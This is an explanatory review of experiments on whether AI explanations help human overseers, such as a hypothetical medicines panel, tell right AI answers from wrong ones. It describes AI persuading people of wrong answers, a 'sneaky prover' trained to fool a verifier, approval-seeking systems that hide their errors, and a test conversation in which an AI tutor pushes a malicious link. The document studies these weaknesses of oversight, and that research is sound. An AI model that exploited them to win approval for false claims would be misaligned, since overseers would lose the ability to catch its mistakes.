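Across four experiments, the model changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. These figures count only conversations where the model disagreed with the person's first answer and where its past accuracy gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The 10-point gap was concentrated among people who had been sure of their answers. Jones and colleagues estimate a gap of about 1 point for people who had rated their confidence at 50 out of 100, and about 17 points for those at 90.

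Most of that difference came from people who already had the right answer. The model could talk them out of it an estimated 82% of the time when their confidence was 50, and 60% of the time when it was 90. So people resisted false arguments mainly when they already held a correct belief. The medicines panel has no such belief about the heart drug, which puts it closer to the people for whom it made almost no difference whether an argument was true.

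One comparison gives more support to explanations. In the third experiment, some participants had a conversation with the model while others saw only its recommended answer. During the first four rounds, when participants received no feedback, conversations persuaded them 81% of the time for right answers and 48% for wrong ones. The recommendation alone persuaded them 25% of the time for right answers and 32% for wrong ones. The discussion seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But participants had been confident on these questions, and the comparison isn't entirely clean, because a model that argued for a right answer in one round had also done so in every earlier round.

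People also failed to learn from the model's record unless someone told them the right answers. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, a model that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded people in 89% of the final conversations, compared with 90% for a model that had been right all four times. In the first experiment, where participants saw the correct answer after each round, the figures were 61% and 95%. When nobody can check a judgment, an overseer may wait years for such feedback or never get it.

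It is unclear whether better models weaken whatever advantage the truth has. In the fourth experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for right answers and 33% when they argued for wrong ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Arguing for the right answer raised GPT-5's success rate by less, although this difference could be chance. On the same set of questions, the older GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer, and GPT-5 never conceded. The participants earned nothing for accuracy, so a panel with lives at stake might well think harder. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

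AI can also persuade people through the number of claims it makes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. On average, the AI systems shifted people's agreement by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. It then did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

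The number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the experimental conditions, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

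Policy positions have no agreed correct answers, so this study can't measure discrimination. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation across 13 conditions, although the experiment with the slowed-down AI supports it. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would be more reassuring in an election campaign than for the medicines panel, which votes soon after reading the explanation. A panel that receives ninety pages of claims has reason to worry if readers respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false.

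### Training for checkability

Developers don't have to reward approval alone. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and trained a model in two roles:

- A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, accepted.
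- A sneaky prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

Meanwhile, the verifier learned from both kinds of solution to predict which were correct. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, exposing the verifier to new tricks that it learned to catch. As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under a time limit also became more accurate on the helpful prover's work, although only the small model had checked solutions during training.

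A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions became harder for people to check. In the heart drug case, a developer might have to choose between a system that is right more often and one whose mistakes the panel is more likely to notice.

The result only partly answers the critics. Training can favour explanations that help a reader judge correctly, so selection for mere persuasiveness is not inevitable. But people, who unlike the verifier had not practised on the sneaky prover's tricks, became less accurate on its solutions as training continued. A person reading a clear, convincing solution therefore still needs some assurance from another source that it came from the helpful prover.

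The method also needs an answer key, because the trainer has to know which solutions are correct in order to reward one prover and train the verifier. In terms of the counting argument, the key selects for truth, which approval could not do. For medicines, the key could come from old drugs with a settled record, and panel members could practise on deceptive explanations of those drugs, as the verifier did. But old cases alone couldn't show whether that skill would carry over to a new kind of drug.

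### When a well-meaning system is wrong

An honest AI could cause the same problem as one that is indifferent to the truth. Suppose an AI sincerely wants to help people reach the right moral views, but is mistaken about how to weigh a small risk of death against a large benefit to many patients. It would explain its view faithfully and as well as it could. If it argues better than any human philosopher, it may convince the panel, and then everyone else. Checking for deception would not reveal the mistake, because the AI would believe what it was saying.

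Ordinary training could make this more likely. If a developer asks philosophers to rate an AI's ethical arguments, the AI learns to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, and the developer has no answer key to check the ratings against. The developer could instead penalise the AI whenever it persuades people of something provably false, hoping that it becomes persuasive only when it is right. This might work for mathematics, but the developer would have to hope that the AI would behave the same way in ethics, where people disagree about what counts as a proof.

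Jones and colleagues note that the right answers in their study were generally also the ones the model would have given if simply asked. The small advantage they found for truth may therefore be an advantage for whatever the model already believes, which a sincere but mistaken system would also have. Their human persuaders provide some evidence against this explanation. When arguing for the right answer, they succeeded 57% of the time if they had first got the question wrong and 55% of the time if they had got it right. But the questions covered subjects such as physics and probability, where listeners may recognise a correct argument even when the speaker doesn't believe it. It is much less clear that they can do this in ethics.

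## Do explanations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones?

Researchers can test this by showing some people only the AI's answer and others the same answer with an explanation, then comparing how often each group accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. In an experiment that became a model for later ones, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had 1,626 people judge reviews or solve logic problems with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People shown explanations were not significantly more accurate than people shown only the AI's answer and confidence score, because explanations tended to help when the AI was right but, on two of the three tasks, tended to hurt when it was wrong.

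### Medical diagnoses

A later experiment measured both effects. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 15 diagnostic decisions each. The students judged how probable the diagnoses were, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, and then judged again. Some students, chosen at random, also saw an explanation of the advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where GPT-4 was right, and lowered it by 4.9 points in the rest.

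These figures imply that explanations produced a net gain in accuracy of about 3.3 points, but improved the students' ability to tell good advice from bad by much less. If each case had only two possible diagnoses, explanations raised the students' acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points and of wrong answers by 4.9 points, so the gap between the two widened by only 1.4 points. Most of the gain in accuracy came from students accepting more of the AI's advice, which was usually right. With an AI that was right only half the time, the same two effects would have raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

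In every 100 cases, explanations led students to accept about 4.6 more right answers and 1.3 more wrong ones. A medicines panel that reacted the same way would do better with explanations only if approving a dangerous drug were less than about 3.5 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Even the small improvement in students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is uncertain. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated version of the same study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports that acceptance rose by 4.3 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones, which would mean a net gain of about 1.9 points but a slight fall in that ability.

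### Problems that people could not solve

Medical students can often make a diagnosis themselves. For *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted judges whose position was closer to the medicines panel's. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. They expected them to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

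One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace
- a defence of the answer, which another model wrote afterwards
- arguments both for and against the answer, also from another model

People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, a gap of 6 points. People who also saw traces accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, which widened the gap to 21 points. The gap was 15 points with summaries, 16 with one-sided defences and 21 with arguments for and against.

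In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation lowered false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was 47% with the answer alone, 42% with traces, 44% with one-sided defences and 41% with two-sided arguments. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided defences are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

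People who read the two-sided arguments accepted 57% of all answers, the same as people who saw no explanation, whereas people who read traces accepted about 65%. An overseer who mainly fears wrong approvals would therefore prefer the two-sided arguments, whose readers accepted 47% of wrong answers.

All of these differences could be due to chance, because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments. Even if the judgments were all independent, an explanation would have to raise discrimination by roughly 19 points to be statistically significant, and none did.

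### More agreement, but not more accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of their 20 decisions, participants learned whether they were right.

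Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation, but the extremely persuasive explanations, which included exaggerated and manipulative language, had no clear effect. Participants may have found them unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones. Explanations seemed to weaken this tendency, since much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

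Some judgments have no known right answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 proposals for a global health competition. Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, or with the recommendation and a rationale. Those with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. Adding the rationale made no difference when the criteria were objective, but when they were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale.

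This result measures how much people agreed with the AI but not whether they were right to agree, so it can't show whether adding a rationale increases or removes the benefit of a bare recommendation. It is still troubling for the medicines panel because the effect appeared on the criteria where screeners had the fewest facts to check the rationale against.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). One group could see answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, and a second could also see short summaries of its reasoning. A third group saw full reasoning traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, because GPT-5 provides only summaries. Both models got five of the ten problems right. People averaged 6.18 correct with the answer alone, 6.11 with summaries and 5.46 with full traces.

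Summaries showed no benefit over answers alone, and that comparison is fairly clean. The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret, because that group used a different model and had to press a button to see its final answer. Over-reliance could explain the drop. Anyone who copied the AI throughout would have scored 5, and this group's scores were closer to 5 and less spread out than the others'. About 35% of the group said the AI was their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. But the scores combine problems the AI got right with problems it got wrong, so the long traces may instead have confused people.

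| Study | Participants and task | Added to the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 recruits; reviews and logic problems | Explanation (everyone saw the AI's confidence) | Accuracy often rose | Accuracy fell on two of three tasks | No significant change |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students; diagnoses | Explanation | Accuracy up 6.3 points | Accuracy down 4.9 points | Accuracy up about 3.3 points |
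| Palod and colleagues | 125 high-school graduates; exam problems | Full trace | Acceptance rose from 60% to 75% | Acceptance stayed at 54% | Accuracy rose from 54% to 60% |
| | | One-sided defence | Acceptance rose from 60% to 74% | Acceptance rose from 54% to 58% | Accuracy rose from 54% to 58% |
| Marusich and colleagues | 320 adults; income and course results | Explanation in one of three styles | Reliance rose somewhat | Reliance rose at least as much in some groups | No significant change in accuracy |
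| Lane and colleagues | 228 screeners; health proposals | Rationale | No answer key | No answer key | Agreement up 12 points on subjective criteria only |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 559 adults; logic problems | Summary | — | — | Score of 6.11 instead of 6.18 out of 10 |
| | | Full trace from another model | — | — | Score of 5.46 instead of 6.18 out of 10 |

Explanations usually made people more willing to agree with the AI, as the critics expect, but their effect on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones varied. That ability barely changed among the medical students, may have improved among the high-school graduates, and seems to have declined in the income and course predictions. Conversations with an AI also appeared to improve it in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

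One small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), reports a much larger benefit. Its 20 volunteers answered questions about how far one party should trust another, and their accuracy was about 29% higher when they had explanations from a language model. Some of this gain may have come from seeing the model's answers, unless the volunteers also saw those answers when they had no explanations.

### Why people accept explanations they have not checked

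Psychologists call a text fluent if it is easy to take in. Readers may mistake this ease for their own understanding or the writer's competence. Fernandes and colleagues think people who read their reasoning traces made this mistake. Both groups that saw reasoning rated the AI as more trustworthy, interesting and exciting to use than the answer-only group did. People who found it more exciting also overestimated their own scores by more, even after the researchers controlled for trust.

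The evidence for this account is thin. All three groups thought they had solved about eight of the ten problems, so traces didn't make people think they had done better. The group with full traces overestimated its scores more because it did worse without noticing. Even in the researchers' own statistical model, enjoyment of using the AI accounts for only about a fifth of that group's extra overestimation. A questionnaire about enjoyment also doesn't directly measure how easy the text was to read.

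There is better evidence that people are poor judges of how much an explanation helps them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for planted errors in short reasoning traces. Thirteen participants preferred traces that began with a plan, and eleven preferred plain step-by-step traces. But participants found the error 57% of the time in the traces with plans and 96% of the time in the plain ones.

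A coherent argument can also mislead people. Readers who can't tell whether its premises are true can still see whether its parts fit together. Suppose the AI's dosage model for the heart drug assumes that the liver breaks the drug down twice as fast as it does. Every later step may follow correctly from that mistake, and the panel will then find no contradictions in the ninety pages.

When the adviser is human, the quality of an explanation may be a reasonable clue to whether the advice is right. Khanna and colleagues cite research by Graeber and colleagues on people who gave each other financial advice. Explanations helped correct advice to spread more than incorrect advice, mainly because people gave richer explanations for correct answers, and these were especially persuasive. Khanna and colleagues argue that this clue disappears with AI, whose explanations of right and wrong medical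 advice are about equally rich. The medical students treated advice with an explanation as if it were 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

The high-school graduates seem to have relied heavily on such impressions. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. But their impressions were only a weak guide to whether the answer was right. Figures from Palod and colleagues imply that R1 was wrong in about 45% of the cases where readers found the trace helpful and 56% of the cases where they didn't. Readers also said 83% of the time that the one-sided defence helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace, even though another model had written the defence afterwards.

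Third, long explanations may discourage checking because they take too much effort. About 10% of the people who saw full traces in the LSAT experiment found them a burden, and some asked the AI for something shorter. Yet the three groups reported almost the same workload. This doesn't rule the idea out, since people who give up on checking have less work to do. The idea fits the income and course predictions less well. The explanations there were of similar length, but people who saw extremely persuasive ones took longer to decide than the other groups and were no more accurate.

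Lane and colleagues offer some evidence that effort matters. They recorded how often screeners clicked on the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to read. These screeners may have found mistakes in the rationale, or they may have already disagreed and clicked to look for reasons to support their view.

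### What happens when the AI is far more capable than the judge?

In most of these experiments, people could do at least part of the task alone, which probably helped them notice bad explanations. When the AI in the study by Bansal and colleagues misjudged a book review, people were 5% more accurate with an explanation than without one. Most of the reviews it misjudged were ones that people working alone usually got right. A far more capable AI would make few mistakes of that kind, so its overseers would lose this protection.

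But explanations may do the most harm to people who can judge answers well without them. Among the high-school graduates, those who said they knew how to solve a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 64% when they also saw the trace. Those who said they couldn't solve it were right 47% of the time with the answer alone, no better than guessing, and 59% with the trace. These groups were small, and the problems were in subjects the participants had studied at school.

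A medicines panel that saw only the AI's verdicts would have almost no ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Explanations could reduce that ability only if the AI's arguments for false claims were more convincing than its arguments for true ones. Even if they weren't, explanations could make the panel more willing to approve dangerous drugs.

These experiments are probably too favourable to explanations, because most of the wrong answers were ordinary errors by models that nobody had told to mislead people. An ordinary error can leave signs in the explanation, such as a step that doesn't follow, which may be why traces seemed to help the high-school graduates. A system that has learned to win approval would tend to remove those signs, like the AI that drafts twenty explanations and submits the most convincing.

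A more capable AI would also be wrong less often, which could make explanations look better than they are. If the AI in the medical experiment had been right 95% of the time and explanations had produced the same two effects, the net gain would have been 5.7 points instead of 3.3. But the students might well have been worse at catching its errors, since people who have seen fifty correct recommendations in a row have little reason to examine the next one closely. R1 was wrong on half of the exam problems, which gave participants more reason to doubt it than they would have to doubt a very reliable system.

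The participants were mostly students or online workers who spent a few minutes on each decision for a small reward. A panel of specialists with more time might make better use of an explanation, mainly when the AI is only slightly more capable than they are. If the AI is far more capable, more of its argument will be beyond their knowledge, and extra time will help only with the parts they can check.

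Knowledge of the subject does not reliably protect people either. In the medical experiment, competent students who were suitably unsure of their diagnoses lost the most accuracy, 12.4 points, when wrong advice came with an explanation. Lane and colleagues found similar effects for experts and non-experts, although they counted anyone with ties to the organisation behind the competition as an expert. In the LSAT experiment, people who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more carefully overestimated their scores by more and did not solve more problems.

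People can also know a subject without having practised catching an AI's errors in it. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. both gave people some practice by telling them after each decision whether they had been right, but explanations still did not improve accuracy overall.

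## What kind of explanation makes an answer easier to check?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations have had mixed results in experiments because only some of them help people check the AI's answer. On their account, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify that answer, however clear or faithful the explanation is.

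### A path through a maze

Their main example is a maze. Someone has to decide whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI says that one does. With only the answer, the person can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the route, they can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. They then need to solve only the mazes where the route fails, so the person and the AI together can do better than either alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person.

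An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the factors that weighed most, such as age and number of previous arrests. The list may describe exactly how the AI reached its prediction, but a reader still can't tell from it whether this defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld expect readers to feel reassured when the factors match their own beliefs and to explain away any differences.

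Highlighting text can let a reader check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If the AI gives the year a bridge opened, it can highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that states the year, and the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it classifies a restaurant review as positive, it can highlight the phrases that led it to that answer, but the reader still has to weigh them against the rest of the review.

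Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In five of them, explanations helped people working with an AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone, and in all five people could use the explanation to check the answer. These tasks included mazes and trivia questions. In three more comparisons, people working with an AI also outperformed both, but they did so even without explanations, when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This pattern fits the thesis, but it is not an independent test, because the results were already out when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking.

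Even in the maze, a drawn route can prove that a way out exists, but no single route can prove that there isn't one, because if it crosses a wall, another may still work. The medicines panel has the same problem. If the AI says that the heart drug is dangerous, it can point to a patient whose liver failed, and the members can look up the record. It has no comparable record to show them that the drug is safe, because that would mean ruling out every way the drug could cause harm.

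Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the exit with the shortest route. They predict that drawing only the route to that exit won't do much to help a person check the answer, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. Drawing the shortest routes to all three should help, since the person can compare them. Even then, the person would have to trust that the AI had not drawn a needlessly long route to an exit it had rejected.

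### Evidence without the verdict

A more direct test varies the form of help while keeping the AI's answers the same. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, did this with a fact-checking task. Participants recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers had a trusted label for each of the 1,918 sentences.

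An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences. It split each into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while a majority vote of people working alone was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for these sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

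They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it had low confidence. One group worked alone, and nine others each saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows the main results for the 280 sentences. "Rose" and "fell" mark statistically significant changes.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
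|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Rose to 79.3% | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Overall verdict | Rose | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Rose | Fell |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| All of these and confidence | Rose to 84% | Fell |
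| One case for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people the quotations with the search results was the only kind of help that improved accuracy overall. Search results alone made no difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI finding the relevant quotations. People still had to judge what the quotations meant, much as the person with the maze has to trace the line. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did even better on the sentences it had judged correctly, but worse than people with no help on the ones it had misjudged.

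These figures also imply that quotations improved discrimination from about 33 to 43 points. This estimate counts every incorrect rating of a sentence the AI got wrong as agreement with the AI, although some raters may have said they couldn't judge. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have helped even when the verdict was wrong, because an AI can find the right passage and then misread it.

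In a follow-up experiment, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. Combining these people's majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But some of that gain probably came from practice, because the 89.3% came from the first round, while the follow-up was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds. When the researchers later repeated the test with practised raters who had no help, accuracy was 90.3%.

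The practised raters no longer benefited from quotations, presumably because they had become better at finding evidence themselves. The full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. So help that is useful to a beginner can be useless to a more skilled person, and a more persuasive form of it can be harmful. A judge who could never find or interpret the evidence alone would still need help, but would also be less able to notice when it was wrong.

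The arrangement also leaves many mistakes unreviewed. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and nobody reviewed about 125 of these because the AI was confident about them. Better evidence can't help overseers catch those mistakes.

### Do people look at the evidence?

Quotations show people the evidence directly, but many AI products offer links instead. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations separately. They asked 308 US adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and people in a preliminary test had got fewer than half right. An AI called Theta gave a prepared answer to each question, with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

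| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more likely. Explanations made people accept more of both. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs. But adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

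The links could expose a wrong answer because they led to real pages that were mostly accurate, whichever answer Theta had given. In their comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it. Links would offer less protection against wrong answers if the AI chose them to support its answer.

Participants opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. If all the benefit went to the people who opened links, their discrimination must have risen by nearly 60 points. That is possible, because a single page could settle a question. But some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would also make them more willing to accept wrong answers.

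Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when they saw no explanation. One of Theta's explanations, for example, stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Readers can check for such contradictions without outside knowledge, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and a consistent false explanation would pass the check.

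People look at evidence far more often when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two documents beside each verdict, and 64% opened both for every claim. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

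| Explanation shown | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The small differences between the groups could easily be chance. But explanations did change how much evidence people opened. In the group without them, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Perhaps explanations saved people some reading with no downside, because those who were suspicious could still open a document. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation, or had noticed that the explanation didn't match the evidence.

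Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is central to how people judge an AI's claims. Participants said they used it in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But everyone had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much it improved their decisions. The study does show that people need ways to judge the evidence itself. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked instead for features such as statistics, which an AI could easily supply.

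### When written reasons helped

The results so far suggest that an AI should give people evidence without its reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result against this in *The Persuasion Paradox*. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT logic questions, each with an answer from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw an AI explanation, an explanation written by experts or the AI's stated probability for each option.

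Students who saw the AI's answer and its explanation scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI itself. They agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2%, compared with 62.5%) and found the correct answer more often when it was wrong (47.5%, compared with 27.5%). The expert explanations raised the answer-only score to just 55.5%, and the probabilities left it at 47.0%.

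This is a large effect, but each group had only 20 students, and people who saw the AI's explanations still failed to correct more than half of its errors. Fernandes and colleagues used similar logic questions and found no improvement from summaries of GPT-5's reasoning. One reason the results differ may be that Cohen and colleagues asked the AI for one or two sentences on how each of the four options related to the argument. This resembles drawing the routes to all three exits in Fok and Weld's maze, because readers could compare the AI's choice with the other options.

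The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people chose the missing shape in a three-by-three grid. The AI was again right 60% of the time. Of 100 students, those who worked alone scored 24.6%, those who saw the AI's answer scored 53.5%, and those who also saw a written explanation scored 57.0%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over seeing the answer alone. Students with explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities. The researchers write in the abstract that explanations substantially suppressed recovery, but they acknowledge in the discussion that the differences in recovery between the forms of help were not significant.

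In a separate experiment with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's answer first and then its explanation. Accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

Text explanations may be easier to check for logic questions than for visual puzzles because logic questions are themselves written in words. Suppose an argument concludes that a new bus lane reduced traffic because a roadside counter recorded fewer cars. Option B states that the council moved the counter to a quieter street, and the AI explains that this weakens the argument. A student can reread the argument and the option and see that the AI is right. Now suppose the AI explains a visual puzzle by saying that each row gains one triangle, so the missing panel must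 have three. The student has to match the words to the shapes and count the triangles in several panels. Even if the count is right, two answer options may both have three triangles and differ in shading, which the explanation never mentioned.

The instructions to the AI may have mattered too. For the puzzles, the researchers asked only for the logic behind the best choice, so the explanations didn't argue for or against the others. The puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes miscounted shapes. Cohen and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause because so much differed between the two studies. Researchers could easily test whether discussing every option matters by giving people the same logic questions with comments on either the chosen option or all four.

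### Showing two answers or splitting the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which Jain also led, tested two other forms of help on a much wider range of questions. These covered science, logic, factual searches, long stories, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI, a smaller OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, was right far more often than the participants (68.9% compared with 49.9%, by majority vote).

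Sending people the questions the AI was unsure about raised accuracy only slightly, to 69.3%, and the gain could be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were, and on the deception questions it didn't predict them at all. The approach that worked for Jain and colleagues may therefore fail where oversight matters most.

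For 122 questions that the AI was unsure about, the researchers gave some people its two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. When the AI's main answer was right, this raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

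Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. Jain and colleagues called almost the same pattern ideal when quotations produced it, because people did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The lack of harm is less reassuring here because people without help got only 19.3% of these questions right, so the AI could not have lowered their accuracy much.

The researchers also looked at individual questions and concluded that suggestions helped most when they reduced the effort of checking. For example, people who saw a suggested answer to a question about a long story knew what to look for when they went back to the text. On tedious questions, people tended to use the suggestion to avoid the work. They also seemed to favour the AI's first suggestion even when the second was right, so showing an alternative doesn't guarantee that people will consider it.

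The other form of help split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The AI answered those it was confident about, passed the rest (about a fifth) to a person, and combined all the answers into a final one. This method did not clearly improve accuracy, whether the AI had originally been right or wrong. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on questions the AI had got right and rose by 1.2 points on those it had got wrong, but both changes could be due to chance. The paper attributes the lack of a greater benefit when the AI had been right to people not seeing the AI's answers, but according to its description of the interface, each smaller question came with an AI answer.

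Splitting a question seemed to help when it consisted of separate parts. On questions that required several factual searches, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On the long stories, it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI answered almost every part itself, and the result only matched the AI's own accuracy. On a dozen expert science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%. These questions required people to consider several technical constraints together, and the participants lacked the necessary knowledge.

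Every final answer to the deception questions was wrong. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. Participants had to decide whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, but the AI split this into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground-cover plants. Someone could have answered all ten correctly without considering the deception. A medicines panel that let an AI divide up the question of a drug's safety could likewise check every part it was given without learning that one was missing.

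### When the judge cannot understand the evidence

In most of these experiments, people could understand the evidence once they found it. Anyone can compare two population figures or reread an argument about a bus lane. Fok and Weld's thesis depends on people knowing enough to understand the evidence, since even a drawn route is useful only to someone who knows that it must not cross a wall.

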